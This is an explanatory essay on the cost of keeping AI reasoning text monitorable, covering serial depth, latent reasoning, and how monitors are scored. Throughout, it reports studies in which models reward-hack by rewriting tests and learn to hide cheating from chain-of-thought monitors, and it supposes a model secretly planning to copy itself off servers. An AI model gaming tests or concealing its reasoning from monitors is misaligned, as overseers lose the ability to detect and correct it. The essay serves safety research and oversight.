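# The monitorability tax: what it costs to keep AI reasoning readable, and what level of agreement that cost calls for

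## How AI models reason in text, and why the text can be monitored

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that an AI language model writes while it works on a problem, before it answers or between actions. Developers adopted it because it makes models better at hard problems. It also lets an outsider follow much of the work, and researchers have used it to catch models cheating on tests or planning to deceive. Some newer designs may be cheaper or more capable, but they do more of the work inside the network, where people can't read it directly. The monitorability tax is the capability, compute or money that a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable.

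The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well an observer can work out what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor is the person or system that does the checking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes a now common arrangement in which one language model reviews another's actions, its CoT or both, to block a harmful action before it takes effect.

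### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, it runs the text so far through its network once, which is called a forward pass. The network is a stack of layers, and each token enters the bottom layer as a long list of numbers. Each layer updates the numbers, partly by using what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, and passes the result up. The model converts the top layer's output into a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. Nearly all leading models use this design, called the transformer.

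A model has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do a vast number of calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to come after it. Adding 1,000 numbers takes only ten rounds, because the model can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Parallel calculation is of little help in squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeating this 1,000 times, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps a model can finish before it has to write something down.

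*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that writing intermediate steps expands what transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve. If such a model must answer at once, it can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve however long the input is. If it can first write T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve. The paper's experiments fit the theory, with chain of thought greatly raising accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially for models with few layers.

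The amount a model writes also matters. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems. These theorems concern idealised models and ever longer inputs, so they explain why a limit exists but not where it lies for a particular commercial model.

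### One problem, followed through

*What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) reproduces a classic example. The task is to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given 16 balls in all, half of them golf balls, and half of those blue. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered 8 when it had to reply immediately, which is the result of halving only once. When the prompt ended by inviting it to think step by step, the model wrote that there were 16 balls, then that 8 were golf balls, then that 4 of those were blue.

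The "8" in the second attempt was an ordinary token. The next forward pass took it in at the bottom of the stack with the rest of the text, so the later passes had one halving left to do instead of two. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares the text to a journal in which the model writes an intermediate thought after one pass and takes it back in for the next, repeating this until it is fairly confident or reaches a cap on thinking time. Current models can do the juggler sum without notes, but they need them for problems with far more steps.

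Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues proposed such a test in 2023, and Tekofsky illustrates it with a model that multiplies the numbers from 1 to 5 and writes down 120. If the experimenter changes the written product to 100, the model's final answer becomes 100. If the experimenter cuts the text off before the product appears, the model guesses 50. Neither change should have affected the answer if the model had computed it outside the text.

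At first, models reasoned this way only when prompted to. In 2022, researchers at Google Brain found that such prompts raised performance on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic tasks by 6 to 90 percent. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The main training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result.

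### The argument for monitoring the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating readable reasoning as a safety asset. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and several smaller research groups wrote it, and its endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

In a transformer, information can move up from one layer to the next and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can't move back down. A result computed near the top layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought (CoT), which serves as the model's working memory.

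This shows that the text contains something the model needs, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. The paper's argument that people can understand it is based on training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, and afterwards it tends to use words much as people do. The paper calls the combination the "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its CoT as working memory, and that by default humans can understand that CoT.

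The CoT may also reveal more than the final answer, because developers reward a reasoning model mainly for that answer and, if they are careful, don't grade the reasoning. The CoT can then contain things that training discourages in an answer, including an intention to misbehave. Models have written phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in text. The first is necessity, where the model can't complete the task without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, where it could manage without writing but tends to write anyway. GPT-3 wrote out the juggler problem from necessity. Models have since improved, so a current model that spells out the same two halvings does so from propensity.

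The difference affects how much a monitor can catch and how much a clean CoT shows. Suppose a model could copy itself out of a company's servers undetected only after long planning, and could do that planning only in writing. A monitor that reads the plan would then have a good chance of stopping it, and a CoT with no plan in it would be real evidence that there wasn't one. If the model has only a propensity to reason in writing and doesn't need to, a monitor may still catch things it would otherwise miss, but an innocent-looking CoT is only weak evidence that there was no plan.

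The argument has weak points, and the paper acknowledges most of them. It leaves open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work, where a short, simple action could do the damage. Even on a hard task, a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. The paper asks developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train or release, including when considering a new architecture. It does not ask for an unconditional promise to keep CoT as it is, because some kinds of training applied directly to the reasoning might improve safety more than the lost readability would reduce it.

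### What the text leaves out

Each token in a CoT comes from a forward pass that involves a lot of unwritten activity, so the CoT is not a transcript of the model's computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) used a technique to identify the concepts a model is poised to put into words, and found internal reasoning that never appeared in the output.

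Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful when it matches the reasoning the model actually carried out. Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach because, as Tekofsky points out, the full record would be a printout of all the network's activity, which no one could read. Monitorability is a weaker requirement. If a model writes that it will rewrite a test so that it always passes, and then does so, that sentence is enough for a monitor to detect the plan, even though it doesn't explain how the network arrived at it.

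The text does well by that more modest standard. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors given the CoT did far better than monitors given only actions and final outputs, and most leading reasoning models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and judged CoT the most informative monitoring signal now available.

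### Reasoning that never becomes text

Latent reasoning is reasoning that stays in the network's internal numbers. A standard example is Coconut, a method from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A Coconut model switches between a "language mode", in which it writes tokens as usual, and a "latent mode", in which it feeds the list of numbers at the top of the stack straight back in at the bottom instead of picking a token. Training starts from solutions written in words and replaces written steps with these lists in stages. The training objective favours lists that help the model predict the rest of the solution. It doesn't require them to encode the deleted steps, so there is no particular reason they should translate back into sentences.

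Neuralese is the informal name for extended latent reasoning. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) describes it as reasoning that AIs do "in their heads", in a form humans can't reliably understand.

Recurrent depth is a milder change, in which a model runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Such a model is also called a looped transformer. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes its looped model as a proof of concept. The model got much better at reasoning tasks when it ran more loops, without having to put the extra work into words. A looped model still writes tokens, and with few loops it may be no deeper than an ordinary model with more layers. According to Hashim, OpenAI reportedly used the technique in GPT-6 Astra.

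Comparing such designs requires a measure of how much a model can work out between one readable point and the next. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything readable. They count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, rather than layers, because engineers can disagree about what makes up a layer. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations for the smallest they examined and 11,662 for the largest.

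Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean "round up". The logarithms come from adding in pairs, as in the sum of 1,000 numbers above. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to the depth. The table applies the same figures to other designs.

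| Design | Route open to information without passing through text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up the layers, drawing on earlier tokens along the way | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, whole stack run 4 times | Up the layers, back to the bottom, and up again a set number of times | 20,640 |
| Recurrent network | Up the layers, and across from token to token, each step waiting for the last | Grows with the length of the text |
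| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps | From the top of each pass to the bottom of the next, for as long as the reasoning lasts | About 5.2 million |
| Memory that stores internal numbers | Out to storage and into later sessions | No limit set by the model's size |

For comparison, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above about 17,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' count, and depth in such models has grown slowly for years. Looping is harder to classify because its effect on depth depends on the number of loops and on design details. In one variant, the early loops on a new token can use what late loops computed for previous tokens, so depth grows with every token.

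Opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if its meaning comes from pretraining on material that people can understand, and if developers haven't since added new symbols or turned the old ones into a code for internal states. They deliberately ignore whether the text still makes sense after further training, so a model whose chain of thought has turned to gibberish can still have a low opaque serial depth. The measure is a proxy for how much reasoning could go unwritten, not for the quality of what the model writes.

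### How readability can be lost

Training can make a model's reasoning text harder to monitor even if the architecture stays the same. Korbak and colleagues expected that heavy reinforcement learning might move the text away from plain language, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is understandable. Grading the CoT directly can lead a model to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Tekofsky recounts, researchers penalised a model for writing about plans to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating fell at first, but later the model cheated more and no longer mentioned it. Training aimed at the answer can also alter the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

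Models can also come to need less written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two abilities: no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write out any reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how far it can shape its written reasoning on instruction while still solving the task. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more without a CoT, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

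A new architecture could remove the need for text much more abruptly. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over. The developer would at least know about such a switch in advance, because they can calculate opaque serial depth from the planned design before training begins. By contrast, nobody can be sure beforehand how legible a CoT will be after months of reinforcement learning.

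## What the monitorability tax means

The monitorability tax is the extra compute or money a developer needs to make a model that meets a chosen standard of monitorability perform as well as the best model it could build without restriction. If the developer doesn't spend more, the tax is how much worse its best monitorable model performs.

Any figure for the tax therefore depends on the task, the budget, the standard of monitorability and the unrestricted alternative. A developer that accepts monitors catching 80 percent of cheating has more designs to choose from than one that requires 95 percent, so its tax is never higher. Most of the confusion over the phrase arises because researchers have had three different unrestricted alternatives in mind.

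### Three uses of the phrase

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) uses "monitorability tax" for the gains a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought (CoT) directly. In the paper's experiment at OpenAI, penalizing the model for writing about cheating made it better at its tasks before it learned to hide the cheating. A developer that leaves the CoT alone to keep it informative gives up that improvement. The paper's introduction also applies the term to deploying slightly weaker models and to paying more for inference (running a trained model).

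Some benefits of training the CoT are available without it, so forgoing that training for their sake adds nothing to this tax. A company that wants reasoning fit to show customers, for example, can have a second model write a summary and leave the original alone. Baker and colleagues expect capability gains and cost savings to be harder to get another way.

A small model that thinks for a long time can match a large one that thinks briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. In December 2025, OpenAI called this extra compute a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for a small loss of capability, because a developer willing to use the extra compute could get slightly better results by letting the large model think for longer. The comparison leaves out how long users wait for an answer, which could matter a good deal when a small model has to write many more tokens.

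Delaney, Guest and Araujo use the term most broadly in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 report for policymakers, where it means the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability. The alternative that worries them most is an architecture that doesn't reason in human language at all, which might perform as well at lower cost.

These amounts could differ greatly. Evidence that a smaller model can do a larger one's work with modest extra compute is little help in estimating what a company would gain from latent reasoning. A company could also incur all three kinds of tax at once, by leaving its CoT untrained, running smaller models for longer and keeping a text-based architecture.

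### How it differs from the alignment tax

The name adapts *alignment tax*, a term Wiktionary traces to a 2019 speech by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page, it means the extra money, developer time, compute or lost performance involved in making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that reliably tries to do what people want. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance.

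Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, described on the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* page, apply equally well to the monitorability tax. People can try to get developers to accept the tax, for instance by persuading them or helping them coordinate, or they can try to reduce it.

Baker and colleagues cite the 2022 InstructGPT paper when they use the term "monitorability tax". InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and that training lowered the model's scores on some tests of question answering and translation. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on InstructGPT, writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training.

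Unlike an alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up to make a model behave better, a monitorability tax is what it gives up so that people can check the model's behaviour. The model may still be misaligned, and the tax achieves little if nobody does the checking. The two aims can conflict. Baker and colleagues' penalty also reduced cheating at first, so a developer that refuses to train with such a penalty may give up some alignment along with some capability.

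Alignment is also easier to sell than readable reasoning. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made the product better, so for most uses the alignment tax was negative. Customers have less reason to pay for readable reasoning, particularly if they only see a summary of it.

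Finally, an alignment tax can be easier to measure than a monitorability tax. OpenAI could compare GPT-3 before and after its alignment training. A developer that has never built a strong latent-reasoning model has nothing to compare its readable model with, so it can only estimate what it is giving up.

### Private and social cost, gross and net

The private tax is the cost to one developer. Suppose reasoning in text makes a model three times as expensive to run. If one company keeps doing it while its rivals switch to something cheaper, the rivals can undercut it. Its private tax then includes the higher computing bill and the profit on the customers it loses. The lost business isn't a loss to society, because the rivals serve those customers.

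The social cost is the net cost to everyone. If all the companies keep readable reasoning, none of them loses customers to a cheaper rival, but they all use three times the computing power for the same work. Some uses of AI become too expensive, and others arrive later. An agreement among companies can therefore remove the competitive part of the private tax, but not the cost of the extra computing.

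Delaney and colleagues describe a coordination problem of this kind, in which everyone might be better off with readable models, but each developer fears that its rivals will outcompete it. They compare the developer's private tax with the benefit to society. The developer bears all of that tax but receives only part of the benefit, since an accident it prevents might have hurt many others.

Some of the benefit of readable reasoning goes to the developer, which is why the net tax differs from the gross tax. While OpenAI was training a leading model in early 2025, a monitor that read the model's CoT exposed ways of cheating on coding tasks, and staff fixed the faulty tasks as training went on. The monitor detected one widespread trick, skipping the tests, before the researchers did, though Baker and colleagues think the researchers would probably have found it soon afterward. The monitor also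 caught cheats that worked only on particular problems, such as recovering a solution from a file left in the task by mistake. OpenAI now uses CoT monitoring on its internal agents as well as on models in training.

The net tax is the gross tax plus the cost of running monitors, minus what monitoring saves the developer. If keeping reasoning readable added $50 million a year to a company's costs, and monitors cost another $5 million but prevented $20 million worth of spoiled training, the net tax would be $35 million. If the company kept the reasoning readable but didn't monitor it, the net tax would be the full $50 million.

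### Units

A compute multiplier is how many times more compute one method needs than another to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) similarly measured progress by how much less compute it takes to reach a past level of capability. By 2019, training an image classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally. The monitorability tax instead compares two designs at the same date.

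A multiplier means little unless we know which compute it covers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that algorithmic efficiency can refer to either training a model or running it. Leike prefers to measure lost performance by the extra inference compute needed to recover it. If the safer model always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent, or a multiplier of 2.

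Benchmark points at equal compute are easy to understand, but their size depends on the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. On a benchmark with an α of 4, a readable model whose capability is 0.2 below its rival's scores 31 percent when the rival scores 50. On an easier benchmark with the same α, where the rival scores 98 percent, the readable model scores 96. The tax looks like 19 points on the first benchmark and 2 on the second, though the gap in capability is the same.

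The leading models had been gaining about 0.55 a year on this scale, so a gap of 0.2 equals a little over four months of progress. The ten best models in late 2025 were also separated by roughly 0.2, so a company could lose its place among the leaders through a loss that looks minor on an easy test.

An overall score doesn't show how much of a gain comes from unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies estimate how much a new design raises a model's no-CoT capability and how much it raises capability overall, using an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. A disproportionate rise without CoT would be a warning that the design gets its advantage from reasoning that monitors can't read.

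A company's finance department would measure the tax in money, which makes it possible to separate fixed costs from costs that grow with the training run. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, and that most of the work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A fixed cost like that matters less as models get bigger. The cost of an inefficient architecture grows with the training run. If the architecture triples the cost of training, it adds $20 million to a $10 million run and $2 billion to a $1 billion run.

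How large a tax a company can accept also depends on what it uses the model for. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research. If that research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to only 11 percent.

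The tax can be positive or negative depending on the unit used to measure it. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes dividing a model into modules and using only some of them for each token. This should make the model cheaper to run, but the whole model might need more parameters to perform as well, and labelling the training data could make training more expensive. The tax might therefore be negative when measured by the cost of an answer but positive when measured by the cost of training.

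### Converting a multiplier into months

The remaining unit is delay. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* lists date alongside performance and cost as something on which a safer system has to compete, and Leike counts time to deployment as a tax of its own. A compute multiplier can be turned into a delay because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a readable design that needs k times as much compute catches up with its rival's present position after

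months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln r

Ho and colleagues estimate the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 3 equals ln 3 ÷ ln 6, or 0.61, years of improvement (about 7 months), and a multiplier of 10 equals about 15 months. Both figures are sensitive to the yearly rate, as the table shows.

| Compute multiplier | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
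|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

The threefold rate is an older estimate that appears in both the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The tenfold rate is the median from a cross-check by Ho and colleagues, who call the check quite unreliable. Its results ran from 2-fold to 400-fold, so a multiplier of 3 could be worth anywhere from 2 to 19 months. The rate may also be changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. If faster algorithmic progress is part of the reason, the same multiplier is now worth fewer months than the table suggests.

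The formula doesn't apply to savings in running costs, because its yearly rates describe training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that better training algorithms go into the next training run, while more efficient inference can cut running costs immediately. A company that learns to run its models three times more cheaply has a smaller bill or can serve more customers, but it hasn't moved seven months ahead in training.

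It may have moved ahead a little, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts, and more efficient inference reduces the compute they need. Suppose the attempts use 60 percent of all training compute. Cutting their compute to a third reduces the total to 60 percent of what it was, which is a multiplier of about 1.7. At the sixfold rate, that equals about three and a half months, half of what the simple conversion gives.

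The formula also assumes that readable designs keep improving as fast as the field has so far. If most researchers switched to latent reasoning, fewer would work on readable designs, which might then fall further behind. A constant multiplier produces a constant lag, so a company seven months behind this year would still be seven months behind next year. If latent reasoning helps large models more than small ones, the multiplier and the lag will both grow.

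The result also can't be used to predict when a particular company will catch up, because the company can buy more compute. A developer with three times its rival's compute can offset a multiplier of 3 with no delay. Even a fixed budget buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as hardware gets cheaper, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Including that shortens the seven months to a little over six. The delay is shorter still when estimated from the trend in capability scores, because that trend also reflects larger training budgets.

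### When a method improves both

Some methods might make a model both more capable and easier to monitor. Under the exact definition, the tax then falls to zero. It cannot be negative, because a developer free to build any model could build the monitorable one, and would if it were the best. Measured against what developers do now, the tax could be negative, but only until they have all adopted the better method and it becomes the new baseline.

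*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) is the best test case so far. It gives a model an extra round of training in which the model reasons through and answers each question several times. A piece of reasoning earns more reward the more it raises the probability of its own answer, compared with the other pieces in the batch. The training also penalizes the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

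Anwar and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, after training it to write shorter CoTs, which saved tokens but made its reasoning harder to monitor. On a set of difficult science questions, the extra training recovered 56.3 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2 percent of the token savings. Scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed level or rose, so the tax in benchmark points was zero or negative compared with the shortened model. The tax in running costs was positive because about a fifth of the savings were lost, and the extra training also cost money.

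They also used a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. After the new training, a monitor caught 37.4 percent of the cheating, up from 1.4 percent, and the model solved 48.6 percent of the tasks honestly, more than any other version they compared. Both performance and monitorability improved, but a model trained to cheat has more room for improvement than one a company is about to release.

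A model does not automatically become more readable as it becomes more capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and finds that it has only a weak and variable relationship with capability. In a small DeepSeek model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other subjects. In another small model, Qwen3-4B, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding. A version of the DeepSeek model trained to follow instructions was highly monitorable but performed substantially worse.

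## What readability costs in models that already reason in text

Researchers can measure two of the drawbacks described above because they arise in models that companies already run. One is the extra compute needed to run a smaller model for longer, and the other is the performance a developer gives up by leaving the chain of thought (CoT) untrained. Experiments have mostly found small losses in performance, but they measure monitorability much more carefully than these drawbacks.

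### How researchers score monitorability

Any estimate of the tax depends on how well a monitor must perform, so researchers need a way to score monitors. In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of three kinds for this purpose.

Intervention evaluations change one thing about a task and test whether a monitor can tell from the CoT that the change affected the model's behaviour. An experimenter might ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that the answer is B. If the model picks B more often with the hint, its CoT should contain some sign of the hint's influence.

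A model that picks B after seeing the hint might have picked it anyway, which makes the test hard to score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by an intervention only if it wouldn't have happened without it, and nobody can observe that in a single run. If a model picks B in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it, the hint must have caused at least 60 of the 80, but no one can tell which ones.

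Luck can also make a hint look more powerful than it is. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's tests to a newer model, the testers therefore use one set of responses to find the interventions that change the model's behaviour and a separate set to score the monitor. Reusing the first set would favour interventions that had seemed effective by chance.

Process evaluations use tasks with few valid routes to the answer, such as a mathematics problem solvable only with certain theorems. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts a property of the model's output that the experimenters can check for themselves, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

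When the monitor has to give a yes-or-no verdict, its score is

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 90 of the cheating runs and clears 80 of the honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores zero. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, on average, so a monitor with a score of 0.3 is nearly useless.

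The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, although that matters a great deal in practice. If one run out of 1,000 involved cheating, the monitor that scored 0.72 would probably catch it, but it would raise about 200 false alarms on the other runs.

Researchers disagree about whether the monitorability score describes only the model or also the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the model being watched, regardless of the monitor's skill. OpenAI calls it a property of both, and its results support that view. When different monitors read GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning, more capable monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that reasoned for longer. A developer can therefore gain some monitorability by spending more on the monitor, without changing the model.

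Monitors that could see the CoT did better than those that couldn't in almost every setting OpenAI tested, and they gained more from extra reasoning of their own. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

Baker and colleagues had measured the value of the CoT more precisely during the training run in which their monitor exposed cheating. They gave two monitors the same instructions and had each look for two tricks that had spread through the run: ending the program before all the tests ran, and skipping the tests. The monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60 percent of these cases, and the one that also saw the CoT caught 95 percent. For ending the program early alone, the figures were 40 and 93 percent. Both monitors were GPT-4o, which is weaker than the model they were watching, so a good monitor needn't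 be as capable as the model it checks.

### Running a smaller model for longer

To see how monitorability changes with size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. The researchers compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, which they measured by average scores on standard tests in the same three subjects.

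OpenAI found from this comparison that a small model thinking for longer can replace a large one thinking briefly and be easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so less of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

The compute needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. As a hypothetical example, if a small model has a fifth of a large model's parameters but writes 15 times as many tokens, it needs about three times the compute. OpenAI's announcement gives no single figure for the extra compute, which depends on the two models and the effort levels being compared.

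OpenAI found a large gain in monitorability for a small loss of capability, compared with spending the extra compute on the large model. This result is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. They also tested capability on the same kinds of task they had used in training, so the trade-off might be worse on unfamiliar work.

The trade is also least useful where companies most want performance. A smaller model can replace a large one thinking briefly, but it probably can't match the company's largest model at full effort. For the hardest problems, a company may have to choose between its most capable model and a more monitorable one, however much compute it has.

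OpenAI also tried a method that takes less compute: asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model could still see its earlier reasoning, and it wrote a new CoT before replying. Giving the monitor this extra text improved its judgments, especially when the model had done little reasoning the first time. Asking repeatedly helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, which suggests that the model revealed more in its new CoT than it told the user.

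A developer pays for follow-up questions only when it asks them. If it questions 2 percent of runs and each question costs a tenth as much as the original run, its computing bill rises by 0.2 percent. But a question asked after an AI agent has acted may come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

### Giving up the gains from training the CoT

The clearest example of what developers lose by leaving the CoT alone comes from the experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a model for writing about cheating. They gave the model small programming projects with some failing tests and rewarded it when all the tests passed. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed with the model's edits to the tests but failed once they undid those edits.

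With the ordinary reward, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and its CoT showed the cheating plainly. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the CoT caught almost every case.

The researchers then trained another copy, which earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag its CoT. Throughout training, this copy solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated fairly often, and by the end the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model considered some reasonable fixes and which files to look at in its CoT, then rewrote a test so that it would pass.

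Training against the monitor had this effect because the model could pass it either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Whenever the model cheated without mentioning it, it received the full reward, and training made that behaviour more likely. Editing a test takes little planning, so the model could do it without writing anything down. Baker and colleagues think more complicated cheating may be harder to hide for now, because the model may have to reason about it in writing.

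They also checked whether a developer could get the early benefit without training the CoT. They left the original model's training unchanged, but threw away any answer the monitor flagged and let the model try again, up to 32 times. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor still produced more honest solutions than the filtered model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered model's stayed low. But by the middle of training, the filtered model often failed to produce a single acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

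In principle, a developer could keep the early improvement by training against the monitor and stopping before the model learned to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues could tell when the hiding began because they had set up a form of cheating they could detect without the monitor. Developers often have no such check on real tasks, so the paper recommends giving up the improvement.

Google later found a similar effect when it analysed a small existing training run, which wasn't part of any production model, to estimate what training the CoT does (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During the run, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

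Suppose the model had cheated 1,000 times at the start, including 112 times silently. If cheating rose in line with the signs of it, the model would have cheated 1,260 times at the end, including 459 times silently. Hidden cheating would have roughly quadrupled, while someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating was declining. In a comparable run after Google had removed access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that training the CoT caused the change. These figures don't measure whether that training also made the model better at its tasks.

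Keeping penalties away from the CoT may not be enough to keep it monitorable. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalizing a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning, even when the information was relevant to the task. The experiments used toy environments, but the researchers suspect the same thing would happen in realistic ones. If they are right, a developer might also have to limit how it trains a model's answers. That would be a much greater sacrifice, since companies rely on such training to make their products behave well.

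### Training models to write more clearly

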